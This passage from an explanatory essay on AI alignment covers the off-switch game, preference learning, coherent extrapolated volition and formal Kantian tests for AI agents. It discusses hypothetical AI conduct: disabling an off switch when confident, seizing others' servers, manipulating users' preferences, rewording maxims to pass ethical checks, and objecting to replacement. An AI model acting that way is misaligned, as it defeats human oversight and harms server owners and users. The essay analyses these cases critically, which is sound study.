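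Deferring does better because the human blocks the action in most cases where it would do damage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a faultless human, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the human's choice whether the action's value is above or below zero.

This holds only if the choice depends on the value. If lightning sometimes hit the switch, waiting for it would give the robot a mixture of −2 and 0, which is no better than switching itself off.

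The incentive also depends on how uncertain the robot still is. The table below keeps the two possible values at +10 and −20 and varies only the probability the robot assigns to +10.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.88 |
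| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a human, and it does worse by deferring if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the human makes mistakes 20% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is about 89% confident. At 99% confidence, it defers only if the human makes mistakes less than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

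Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

where r measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgment make Δ larger. A strong opinion about the action makes it smaller.

Sometimes a robot is right to ignore its off switch. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But the same calculation can lead a robot to ignore the switch when it is wrongly confident and underestimates the adult in front of it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. As the 90% row shows, uncertainty may not be enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds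 that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have an incentive to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

Designers could keep the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it then defers more but does less good, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the only source of information in their model. If there were other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

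Wright and Sparks agree that uncertainty about our ends is essential, but they think it plays an "ad hoc" role in Russell's account, which leaves unclear what kind of uncertainty the machine needs. They think it should come from reflecting on what there is good reason to pursue. This uncertainty would probably last longer, since watching someone can't settle whether her goals are good. It is less clear that it would produce more deference, because pressing a switch is better evidence of what a person wants than of what is worth wanting.

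### Stated, revealed and informed desires

The game assigns each action a value "to the human" without specifying what that value measures. The simplest candidate is what people say they want. Stated desires are easy to collect, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, relies on them. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the program scores highly.

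But people may ask for the wrong thing. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but not help him.

An agent could instead infer desires from choices, which economists call revealed preferences. It needs some model of how desires lead to choices, including mistaken ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

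exp(β × expected utility of the option)

and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one of two options is better by one unit. With β at 0 the person might as well toss a coin, with β at 1 she picks the better option 73% of the time, and with β at 3 she picks it 95% of the time. The agent works backwards from the choices to the utilities that would make them likely.

People make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging small probabilities and reacting to how a question is worded. An agent also cannot separate a person's desires from her errors by observing her behaviour alone, because someone who always gets what she wants behaves exactly like someone with the opposite desires who always picks the worst option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the agent should assume people use limited time and attention fairly sensibly, and give more weight to decisions they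 made after longer thought. This rules out the absurd reading that a person always picks the worst option, but only because the designers added an assumption about human reason to the data.

A third candidate is informed desire, or what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. An agent serving Fred's informed desires gives him box B. This approach works well in the diamond case, but it helps less when someone knows all the facts and has not thought them through, or wishes she wanted something else.

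### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligent machines, carried the idea much further. He calls what Fred asks for his decision, and what Fred would want on a better footing his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition is a procedure for working out the volition of humanity as a whole. A very capable machine would start from a detailed model of each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change under several improvements:

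1. Knowing more. Fred learns where the diamond is.
2. Thinking faster. You plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought you would see a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
3. Being more the person one wishes to be. Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so his volition does not include the murder.
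4. Growing up together. The machine models people influencing one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The machine then looks for wishes on which the results agree. It considers how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. People also influence the procedure, since the machine is to count only the desires that they would want it to count.

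Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise in predicting what a person would want. "Spread" means that her wishes could turn out in many different ways. "Muddle" means that they contradict each other, as when she would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. If spread and muddle grow too large, the machine should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

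The essay at first also makes it easier for our distant, improved selves to veto something than to demand it. Suppose they would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. That may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky makes the rule optional because he worries that it might make the first version of the procedure too hard to replace.

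Yudkowsky intends the procedure to be replaced. It should work out what people would want to have built in its place, which might be a legislature, a constitution or a different kind of machine. His main reason for this roundabout method is that programmers have no special moral authority. If they write four great moral principles into a superintelligence, those principles may be wrong.

Coherent extrapolated volition is desire-based, since it draws only on what people already care about. It also resembles Humean constructivism, since different starting values could lead the procedure to a different answer. Yudkowsky allows for a more Kantian result. If there were a moral argument that every open-minded human had to accept, the procedure would find it, though he doubts that a single unifying theory exists. A perfectly coherent Caligula might still love torture after the steps applied to each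 individual, but everyone else's objections would stop him.

Nobody knows how to carry out the procedure, and Yudkowsky says that trying to write it as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The off switch poses a second difficulty. An agent that serves idealised desires judges the person at the switch by what she would choose after a great deal of learning and growth. She makes more mistakes by that standard than by her present wishes, and the table shows that a higher error rate weakens the agent's incentive to defer to her.

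Yudkowsky sees a danger in people overruling one another for their own good. If Fred has heard your argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because we are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running their lives. He does not apply the same rule to a genie. He thinks that giving Fred a genie that warns him about a deadly wish and then grants it anyway would not be helping Fred.

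### Ebenezer, Sherlock and a feared operation

Jacob Sparks and Ava Thomas Wright accept much of Russell's proposal but object to its model of the people the machine serves. Russell borrows from economics a model in which each person has stable, consistent preferences among all the lives she might live, and acts to try to get the life she ranks highest. On this model, as on Hume's view, a consistent goal cannot itself be a mistake.

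Ebenezer, the tireless money-maker, is the clearest case against building an assistance agent on the economic model. The agent would check carefully whether he is deluded about what he wants. If it found no sign that he was, it would have to help him get richer, whatever happened to the rest of his life. Sparks and Wright reply that learning a person's objectives and helping with them are separate tasks. It may be reasonable to give Ebenezer full authority over how the agent interprets his objectives, but not over how it assists him. They add that whole societies can prefer bad ends, so checking one person's wishes against everyone else's does not remove the problem.

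Ebenezer would defend his choices, but Sherlock is an addict who keeps using a drug against his own better judgment. He has sensible goals and knows the drug interferes with them, yet he takes it voluntarily. The agent hears him say he wants to stop and sees him continue. On the economic model, it has to decide which of these shows his true preference, and it might conclude that he prefers the drug and help him accept that preference.

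A natural fix is to say that Sherlock wants the drug but does not want to want it, and that the agent should side with the second desire. Sparks and Wright answer that the economic model gives no reason to do so, because it finds only an inconsistency between two desires, and changing either one would remove it. Yudkowsky's procedure does side with the person Sherlock wishes he were. It gives the answer most of us would like, but it does so because it is designed to give such wishes priority.

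*Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) gives a more everyday case. A person declines a medical treatment because they are afraid of the pain, although they know the treatment would serve their overall good. Wright thinks the economic account can make sense of this only by treating the refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. A Kantian would say that the person has all the information they need and is giving in to fear.

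The danger is that an agent that concludes I "really want" the treatment may force or manipulate me into having it. Russell's defenders can point out that most people strongly prefer not to be manipulated, and that an assistance agent would take this into account. Wright replies that the agent would then treat me, at best, like a child who refuses her medicine. This seems right as far as it goes, because in a utility function my desire to make my own decisions is one item among others, and a large enough benefit to my health will outweigh it.

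### Two other pictures of the person

Wright proposes that machines should model people as choosers in Kant's sense, who can set their own ends and act for moral reasons as well as to satisfy their inclinations. In the medical case, a Kantian agent assumes that I have made my own happiness one of my ends and that I need the treatment to promote it. It does not infer that I have chosen the treatment, because I haven't. It puts respecting my decision before helping me with my fear. Wright thinks the preference-satisfying agent has this order backwards. That agent would help with my fear so that I would comply, and would value my consent only as a means to my good, which conflicts with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

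The proposal concerns only how the machine understands us. Wright thinks programmers can make a machine do what is right, but cannot make it freely choose to do so because it is right. She worries more broadly that powerful agents built on the economic model would treat human reason as no different from that of other animals, and might over time turn us into "happy animals".

With Sparks, Wright also develops an alternative based on Aristotle, for whom reasoning well includes having good ends. This seems to conflict with Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Sparks and Wright explain the remark through his comparison with geometry. Someone who wants to draw a square inside a circle looks for steps that are themselves proper geometrical constructions, and if the figure cannot be constructed, no such steps exist.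 Likewise, no one can deliberate well towards a bad end. An orator's true end is good persuasion, which lying to the audience doesn't achieve.

An Aristotelian agent therefore assumes that the wealth Ebenezer wants is the right amount of money, handled well and compatible with the rest of a good life. It would not help him ruin himself for more. It follows Sherlock's judgment and discounts his behaviour because it takes that behaviour as a sign of weak will.

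The Aristotelian model also accounts for feelings, which the economic model mostly leaves out. Carnegie gives large sums to charity because he thinks he should, but he hates doing it. Since he is doing what he prefers, an economic agent may see nothing to help with, whereas an Aristotelian agent would try to help his feelings match his judgment. Emma gives to a beggar one day and ignores another the next, without thinking about either. Both agents would encourage her to reflect, the economic one so that she discovers what she wants and the Aristotelian one so that she learns what is worth wanting.

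The Kantian and Aristotelian pictures agree that the economic one leaves something out, but they differ over Ebenezer, who harms mainly himself. A Kantian agent, which puts respect for his choices first, has much less reason to interfere than an Aristotelian one, which starts from an account of the good life. Sparks and Wright returned to the choice between these approaches in *Models of rational agency in human-centered AI* (2025), which PhilPeople, a directory of philosophical work, lists with the subtitle "the realist and constructivist alternatives". Those labels suit the two earlier proposals, since an Aristotelian agent looks for ends that are good whatever anyone would choose, while a Kantian one asks what a person could choose by reasoning correctly.

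### From preferences to the standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack the economic picture from inside AI research. They call it "preferentism", and say it combines four assumptions:

- People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents, including machines, should maximise expected utility.
- A machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
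- A machine that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

Their central argument is that people derive their preferences from richer ideas, such as whether something is honest, beautiful or healthy. A preference only ranks one option above another, so an agent that learns the rankings without the reasons behind them has little basis for making a new kind of choice.

Sometimes the reasons do not produce a ranking. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good. This violates completeness, one of the four axioms behind a utility function, so any agent that gives her a utility function has to invent a preference for her. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*,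 raises the related concern that when people face choices that transform a life and cannot be undone, an AI system may give them the appearance of a meaningful choice while weakening the abilities they need to make one.

Preferences also change. An agent can cope when people learn more about what they like. It has a harder problem when someone adopts a new way of life, or has come to expect little because they were never offered much. If the agent maximises the satisfaction of people's present preferences, it may find it easiest to change those preferences. Averaging a person's earlier, present and later preferences requires a weight for each period, and the preferences themselves don't determine those weights. In practice, training methods mostly avoid the question. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, they collect people's judgments once, and the finished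 system keeps optimising for those judgments.

Even an agent that does only what users ask can have an incentive to shift their preferences. If it scores points for each request it fulfils and tries to maximize its total, it has a reason to persuade users to make easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would rank different ways of carrying out a given request, but would have no preference about which requests it receives. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

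Serving many people at once makes matters worse. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the machine's do too, and the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The philosopher Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects that when preferences are added together, a large enough sum can override anyone's rights. If enough bloodthirsty Romans enjoy watching Christians being fed to lions, the Romans' preferences outweigh the Christians'. He adds that many preferences reflect prejudice or adaptation to oppression. For Tasioulas, ethics includes asking what our preferences should be, so it cannot take them as the final standard.

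Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a machine should follow the standards that suit its role, and that a general assistant should therefore follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows exactly what you want. When a choice is hard, it helps you make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. It respects the values behind your requests, lets them develop, and does not manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it may try to talk you out of an angry plan to hurt someone, and may refuse to take part.

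Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this while describing it as serving preferences. People who compare a model's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy, so they are applying a standard that somebody gave them. This correction is useful, but someone still has to write the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate it, and Iason Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different values could accept as fair. Both proposals move from desires towards agreement as the basis for an agent's goals.

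### Paternalism, control and feasibility

People worry that a machine allowed to judge which ends are worth pursuing will run their lives. Sparks and Wright consider the answer that some coercion might be acceptable if the machine really understood our good better than we do, and that we would be grateful afterwards. They prefer an answer based on Aristotle's view that only a courageous person knows exactly what to do in the face of fear, and only a compassionate one knows how best to comfort the grieving. Human feelings are the main evidence about what human virtue requires, so a machine trying to learn about it could never simply ignore what people do and believe.

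This lets people give the machine evidence, but it does not give them control. The machine could consider carefully what Ebenezer says and still decide against him. Sparks and Wright say it should not treat the behaviour of obviously vicious or weak-willed people as a guide to what is good for them. The machine would have to decide who those people are.

They concede that their answer does not fully meet the charge of paternalism. Perhaps Ebenezer has a right to be wrong about his own life as long as he harms nobody else. Interfering with Sherlock might require his actual consent, not just the consent he would give if he were more rational. They also raise a political objection from Rawls. Reasonable people disagree about the good life because the question is hard, and citizens who recognise this will not impose their own answer on others. A machine that applied one account of the good life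 to everybody would be imposing an answer in this way.

The objection is stronger when one system advises many people. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging, the practice of steering people gently towards better choices while leaving them free to refuse, could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism" at the scale of AI. An agent that serves people's preferences also carries this risk, as the example of the feared operation shows, because any agent with an estimate of what you really want can find reasons to steer you towards it.

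Sparks and Wright suggest that a thinner account of the good, based on John Stuart Mill, may be enough. The machine could defer to people about their own lives and refuse to help only when they would damage other people's interests that are protected by rights. Russell already accepts part of this, since he rejects perfectly loyal machines that would help their owners harm other people. Under the thin account, Ebenezer could still get expert help in becoming rich, even if he ends up lonely. The account also distinguishes refusing from intervening, because a person whose plan the machine declines to help with is still free to carry it out alone. That freedom is worth less, however, if nearly everything the person does requires the machine.

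A machine that judges ends is also harder to build. It needs to observe choices to learn preferences, but to learn which ends are good, it also needs information about how the things people choose contribute to a good life. Sparks and Wright admit that inferring good ends from human behaviour is less secure than inferring preferences, and they say that researchers have not yet developed the formal tools for inferring good ends.

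Language models have made one part of the task easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that by learning from human text, these models may come to approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, so nobody has to define "greedy" or "manipulative" in a formula. But a model that uses these words as people do may still judge wrongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without a theory of good moral reasoning, we can check a machine's conclusions only against human judgments, which are often wrong.

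Sparks and Wright mention a simpler design, in which programmers pick out some wise people and the machine learns to imitate them. The machine would not have to work out whether these people live well. But the programmers might choose too few people, or the wrong ones, and so put the wrong purpose into the machine in a new way.

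## Testing an agent's goals against universal principles

In a Kantian design, the agent can start with almost any goal, so the designer doesn't have to list the good ends in advance or choose wise people for it to imitate. Before acting, the agent states its maxim and checks it against two versions of Kant's categorical imperative. The formula of universal law requires that everyone could act on the maxim, and the formula of humanity forbids the agent to use anyone merely as a means. Designers can build in both checks whether or not the machine has any reason of its own to run them.

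Suppose a company gives a research agent a calculation that will take all night. The agent finds that it can reach other people's servers and that using them would let it finish sooner. Its maxim is "When I can reach a computer that would help with my task, I will take it over without the owner's consent to finish the task."

### If every agent did the same

*Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard 1985) compares three readings of the requirement that everyone could act on a maxim. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the action would become impossible once everyone practiced it. This works well for false promises, because if everyone short of money promised falsely to repay a loan, lenders would stop accepting such promises and the practice would die out. The reading has trouble with violence. Korsgaard imagines mothers who, to get some sleep, kill babies that cry at night. Killing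 would still be possible however many mothers did this, so the logical reading does not rule it out.

On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if it conflicts with the natural purpose of an action or instinct, or with a harmony of human purposes. Korsgaard objects that the agent may not care about the purpose in question. On the practical reading, which she defends, a maxim fails if the action would stop achieving the agent's own purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. A designer can leave that dispute to historians. The practical reading is convenient because it requires only a maxim and a forecast:

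1. State the maxim, including its purpose.
2. Imagine that the action is the standard way for anyone to achieve that purpose.
3. Ask whether the action would still achieve it. If not, the agent may not act on the maxim.

In the server example, the agent's calculation needs ten uninterrupted hours on a server. Hypothetically, if every agent took whatever it could reach, there might be an even chance each hour that another agent would take the server. The chance of keeping it for all ten hours would then be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The agent's plan works only because other agents leave servers alone, so the maxim fails. Korsgaard treats theft in the same way. A thief wants to have the thing when he needs it, and if everyone stole, he could not count on that.

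A job that took six minutes would have a 93% chance of finishing before anyone interrupted it, so this argument does not rule it out. Korsgaard has a second argument for such cases. The conditions that let a method work may disappear once everyone uses it. If all applicants cheated on an entrance examination, schools would choose their students some other way. Likewise, if agents routinely took over servers, owners would disconnect their servers or lock them down. This argument rules out the six-minute job too, but only if owners could defend their servers, which is a prediction about computer security.

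Some terrible maxims pass the universalization test. Korsgaard concedes that killing for revenge or out of hatred is hard to rule out, because the killer wants an immediate result and gets it however many others do the same. She thinks the formula of humanity handles such cases easily, which is a good reason to use both tests.

### Whether anyone is merely a means

Korsgaard sees a link between the two formulas. If an action works only because most people refrain from it, the agent is using those people. The research agent uses everyone who respects other people's servers and, more obviously, the owner.

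Kant does not forbid using people as means, which would rule out taking a taxi. He forbids using them merely as means. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turn the distinction into something a computer can check. A programmer lists the possible actions, their consequences, the agent's goals and the people involved. Simple true-or-false equations state what leads to what, and a table records whether each event affects each person well or badly. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The main definitions are:

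- A person is treated as a means if she is affected by the action, or by one of its consequences, and that event helps to cause the agent's goal.
- A person is treated as an end if at least one of the agent's goals affects her well and none affects her badly.
- An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

The takeover harms the server's owner and helps the agent finish its calculation, so the agent treats her as a means. The finished calculation does not benefit her, so the agent does not also treat her as an end, and the takeover is therefore impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen have written a software library, HERA, that computes such verdicts automatically.

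This version can be surprisingly strict. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Everyone gains, but Bob's act is impermissible because Alice's happiness is not one of his goals. Likewise, a taxi passenger acts permissibly only if her goals include the driver's earnings.

The principle can also be too lenient, because its definitions leave out consent. Suppose the calculation is meant to find a drug for a disease that the server's owner has. One of the agent's goals now benefits her, so the takeover becomes permissible even though she never agreed to it. Lindner and Bentzen give the example of a man who has his leg amputated to survive, which their principle allows. The same model fits a machine that amputates his leg while he objects, so the principle allows that too. Recording his objection as a further harm would not change the verdict, because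 the model already counts the amputation as bad for him. The verdict would change only if one of the goals were bad for him. An agent with this rule could force treatment on the person in the earlier example who declined it out of fear.

Side effects are another difficulty. Suppose the seized servers overload the local power supply and a clinic loses power. The blackout does not help the calculation, so under the definition above the clinic's patients are not treated as means and the rule does not protect them. Lindner and Bentzen offer a second reading, on which anyone affected by a direct consequence of the action counts as a means. That protects the patients, but it also blocks any project that even slightly inconveniences a bystander who gains nothing from it. They leave the choice to whoever builds the model. The choice matters because much of the harm people fear from capable machines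 would be a side effect.

Neither reading requires an agent to help anyone. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks on, he is not using her, so both rescuing her and leaving her are permissible. For such cases, Lindner and Bentzen add the principle that the agent should choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people.

### Writing the universal law test in logic

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to machines learning values by watching people, because observing what people do and value cannot establish what they ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned conversation from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. Kim and colleagues want to derive the principles by reasoning about action and use observation only to supply facts.

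Their main principle, which Hooker and Kim had developed earlier, is the generalisation principle. An agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. They call the combination of reasons and action an "action plan", which is close to a maxim. In their notation, agent *a* may do A for reasons C only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

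Here ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) means that every agent x takes reasons C to justify doing A. The rest of the bracket adds that the reasons still apply to *a*, and that *a* does A. P means that all of this is physically possible together, and ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe that it is.

Their example is a person who steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security and he could no longer get away with it. The research agent's reasons are that a server would help and that it can take the server and keep it. If every agent with those reasons took servers, it could no longer take one and keep it, so the plan fails.

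The logic shows what would have to be true for the plan to be ethical, which can then be checked against evidence. For the watch, the evidence might come from asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. For an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip, it might come from finding out whether motorists would start to ignore sirens.

Kim and colleagues add two more requirements. The autonomy principle forbids a plan that the agent must believe conflicts with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. If the owner meant to use her server tonight, the takeover violates this principle. The utilitarian principle applies to the actions that pass the other two tests, and requires the agent to choose one that it can rationally believe will do the most good overall. Human welfare therefore counts in this system regardless of what the agent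 wants, but designers still have to decide what welfare is and how to measure it.

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) goes further, arguing from the same principles that a machine that always acts autonomously is always ethical. He defines an action as behaviour that we can explain by the agent's reasons as well as by its circuits or its biology. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation, so it is not an action. Reasons that fail the generalisation principle contradict themselves, and Hooker thinks contradictory reasons cannot explain anything, so unethical behaviour is not action either.

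This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of it follows from the definition of "action". If a machine seizes servers for incoherent reasons, Hooker can deny that it is acting autonomously, but the owners have still lost their servers. For his conclusion to help, designers would have to build a machine whose behaviour depends on coherent reasons. He suggests training a neural network to produce reasons for its output and then testing those reasons. He accepts that some machines will be "clever scoundrels" and that we will need safeguards.

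Hooker's principles also have consequences for control. He argues that a faulty robot should agree to power down for repairs, since otherwise it cannot carry out its duties. But he thinks it would be wrong to throw out an autonomous household robot because a newer model has appeared, as that would conflict with all of the robot's plans. An agent that accepted this reasoning would let people repair it but might object to being replaced.

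Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote the test for a theorem prover, a program that builds and checks formal proofs. The code adds Kant's formula to an existing logic of obligation in about 100 lines. The program proves that lying is wrong and joking is not. A lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, and Singh supplies the assumption that nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it. A joke doesn't need to be believed. The program can list the facts behind each proof, so anyone who disagrees with a verdict can look for the fact they dispute.

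*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a new logic for the test and derives the contradiction in more detail. In the example, Karli plans to make a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. Olson assumes that Karli wills a world where everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, and that she also wills to act on her own maxim in that world. The contradiction also depends on three facts: somebody else wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises only where nobody breaks them. It follows that Karli wills both that her promise will get her the money and that it won't.

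The last of those facts is too strong, since the practice of promising survives some liars. Olson acknowledges the problem and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". A greater worry for safety is that Olson's rule permits a maxim when no contradiction follows from the stated facts, so omitting a relevant fact may lead it to permit a maxim it should forbid.

Olson also proves that Karli may not adopt a policy of never helping anyone. The contradiction is of a different kind, because a selfish policy would still work if everyone adopted it. The proof relies instead on the premise that every agent needs someone's help to stay alive. Olson supports this with human examples, such as infants who need care and sick people who need doctors. A machine that could maintain itself would not need such help, so the proof would not apply to it.

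### One act, several maxims

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of research on giving machines human values, reports that people consider rule-based ethics straightforward to implement but think that interpreting the rules requires background knowledge. In the server case, the logic fits on one line, and most of the difficulty is in describing what the agent is doing.

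| Maxim | If every agent acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take over any computer I can reach, without consent, to finish my task | Agents keep losing computers to one another | Fails |
| Do the same, but only if I am job 4471 and it is 3:12 a.m. on 9 March | One agent takes one computer, once | Passes |
| Balance my workload across the available machines, to finish my task | Computing goes on much as before | Passes |
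| Use anything I do not own whenever it helps with my task | Nobody can rely on keeping anything | Fails |

The first three maxims could all describe the same takeover. Adding a job number and a time makes the maxim so narrow that nothing would change if everyone acted on it. The maxim about balancing a workload leaves out the owner. The last maxim is too broad, because it covers the takeover as well as harmless acts, such as reading a public web page or using a server that its owner has offered to everyone. An agent that described those acts this way would refuse to do them.

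Designers can detect the fault by giving the test several true descriptions of one act. If the verdict changes, it depends on the wording, but designers can't tell from this which wording is right.

Singh gives a standard example of the narrow kind: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." The name is obviously morally irrelevant, but Singh admits that the program cannot determine which circumstances are relevant. Kim and colleagues partly solve this by requiring the agent to state the most general conditions that it takes to justify the action. The watch thief would also have taken a bracelet, so his plan is about items in shops, not watches. Similarly, if job 4471 would also have taken the server at 3:13, the time is not part of its reason. Unlike a human thief, an artificial agent can be copied, so engineers can check this by running copies in slightly different situations.

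This catches an agent that adds details to get past the test, but not one whose reasons really are unusual. For the machine that wants only to compute digits of pi, the most general condition that it believes justifies seizing a server is that the server would help compute pi. Hardly any other agent has that reason, so hardly anything would change if every agent that had it seized servers. The machine therefore passes the generalisation principle without adding such details. The autonomy principle may still stop it, if the owner had plans for her server. But the universal law test is weakest against strange final goals, the ones that make desire-based agents look dangerous.

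Olson tries to block narrow maxims by leaving out circumstances and replacing every name with a variable, so that "Karli" becomes "any agent" and a maxim can no longer apply only to John Doe. A rare purpose can still pass if someone writes it as a single property, such as "has the trillionth digit of pi". Olson also points out that a murder might pass the test if it is described, truthfully, as "Karli destroys a collection of cells". Olson accepts that people may still have to use moral judgment to choose the description.

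We can't fix this by always choosing the broadest maxim, because some restrictions are legitimate. The ambulance driver's plan fails if it covers every trip but plausibly passes if it covers only emergencies. Defenders of the test also redescribe maxims. Kant's critics say that his formula forbids lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Singh's program permits the lie, following Korsgaard's argument that a murderer who conceals his purpose is a liar, so the maxim is really to lie to a liar. The argument does not cover a murderer who announces his plan. Hooker similarly finds that lying to protect a refugee passes if the purpose is stated as withholding information. If everyone told such lies, the authorities would stop believing them but would still not learn where the refugee was.

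Most of us want these answers. But anyone who knows which answer they want, including an agent that wants to keep the servers, can look for a description that gives it.

### Language models as writers of maxims

In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) argues that language models could form maxims and test them even though they are not moral agents. On Kant's view, a moral agent makes its own laws and acts out of respect for them, and Sanwoolu agrees that a program cannot do this. But a child who tells the truth because her parents insist on it acts in line with a moral principle she doesn't yet understand, and a machine could do the same. We would not praise or blame the machine, but the principle would still constrain its actions.

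Sanwoolu then considers an objection from the philosophers Jonathan Dancy and Elizabeth Anscombe that Kant's test applies to finished maxims but provides no method for forming them. For example, causing pain is usually wrong. It may not be wrong if the pain is a legal punishment, but it is wrong if the court convicted an innocent person. An agent has to know that these facts matter before it forms the maxim.

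Sanwoolu says that people do this using practical judgment. For example, you start with the maxim of always keeping promises, notice that you promised Toby $5,000 under duress, revise the maxim to allow for duress, and test the new one. Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, have a functional equivalent. They process each word in relation to the words around it, which lets them distinguish the two meanings of "lies" in "speak no lies" and "he lies down". The comparison is loose, because working out what a word means in context is a different skill from noticing that a promise made under duress may not bind. However, a model trained on enough human writing may well have learned both.

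Sanwoolu's own experiment shows how far this had got by 2024. Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for Harry's maxim and whether it could be a universal law. Gemini answered that Harry was willing to waste energy and that the maxim failed. Asked for other possible maxims, it offered three:

- Harry uses whatever appliances he has, however inefficient. This "likely fails".
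- He cannot afford a better oven. This might pass or fail, depending on how one puts it.
- He uses the oven just this once and will work towards something more sustainable. This is "more likely to pass".

Sanwoolu sees some sensitivity to context here, particularly in the mention of poverty. But Gemini made up Harry's income and plans, which were not in the prompt, and the verdict on the same loaf of bread changed from failing to probably passing. The test should also catch restrictions like "just this once."

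Gemini's reasoning was not very Kantian either. Sanwoolu points out that it objected to the consequences of universal waste, such as depleted resources. On Korsgaard's practical reading, the question is whether Harry would still get his bread if everyone used such ovens, and Gemini gave no reason to think he wouldn't. Sanwoolu suggests a better argument, that Harry cannot consistently will a world without the resources he will sometimes need.

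Gemini had no special training in the test, and Sanwoolu proposes training models to apply it. A model would observe how a Kantian agent behaves, infer the maxims behind the agent's choices, and learn to check them. If it observed someone hoarding resources, for example, it would learn that nobody can consistently will that everyone hoard them. But someone has to find the Kantian agent or write the examples, and decide which maxim each example illustrates. They could choose badly, which is also a risk of the similar proposal, discussed earlier, to imitate wise people.

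### Does the distinction take ethical insight?

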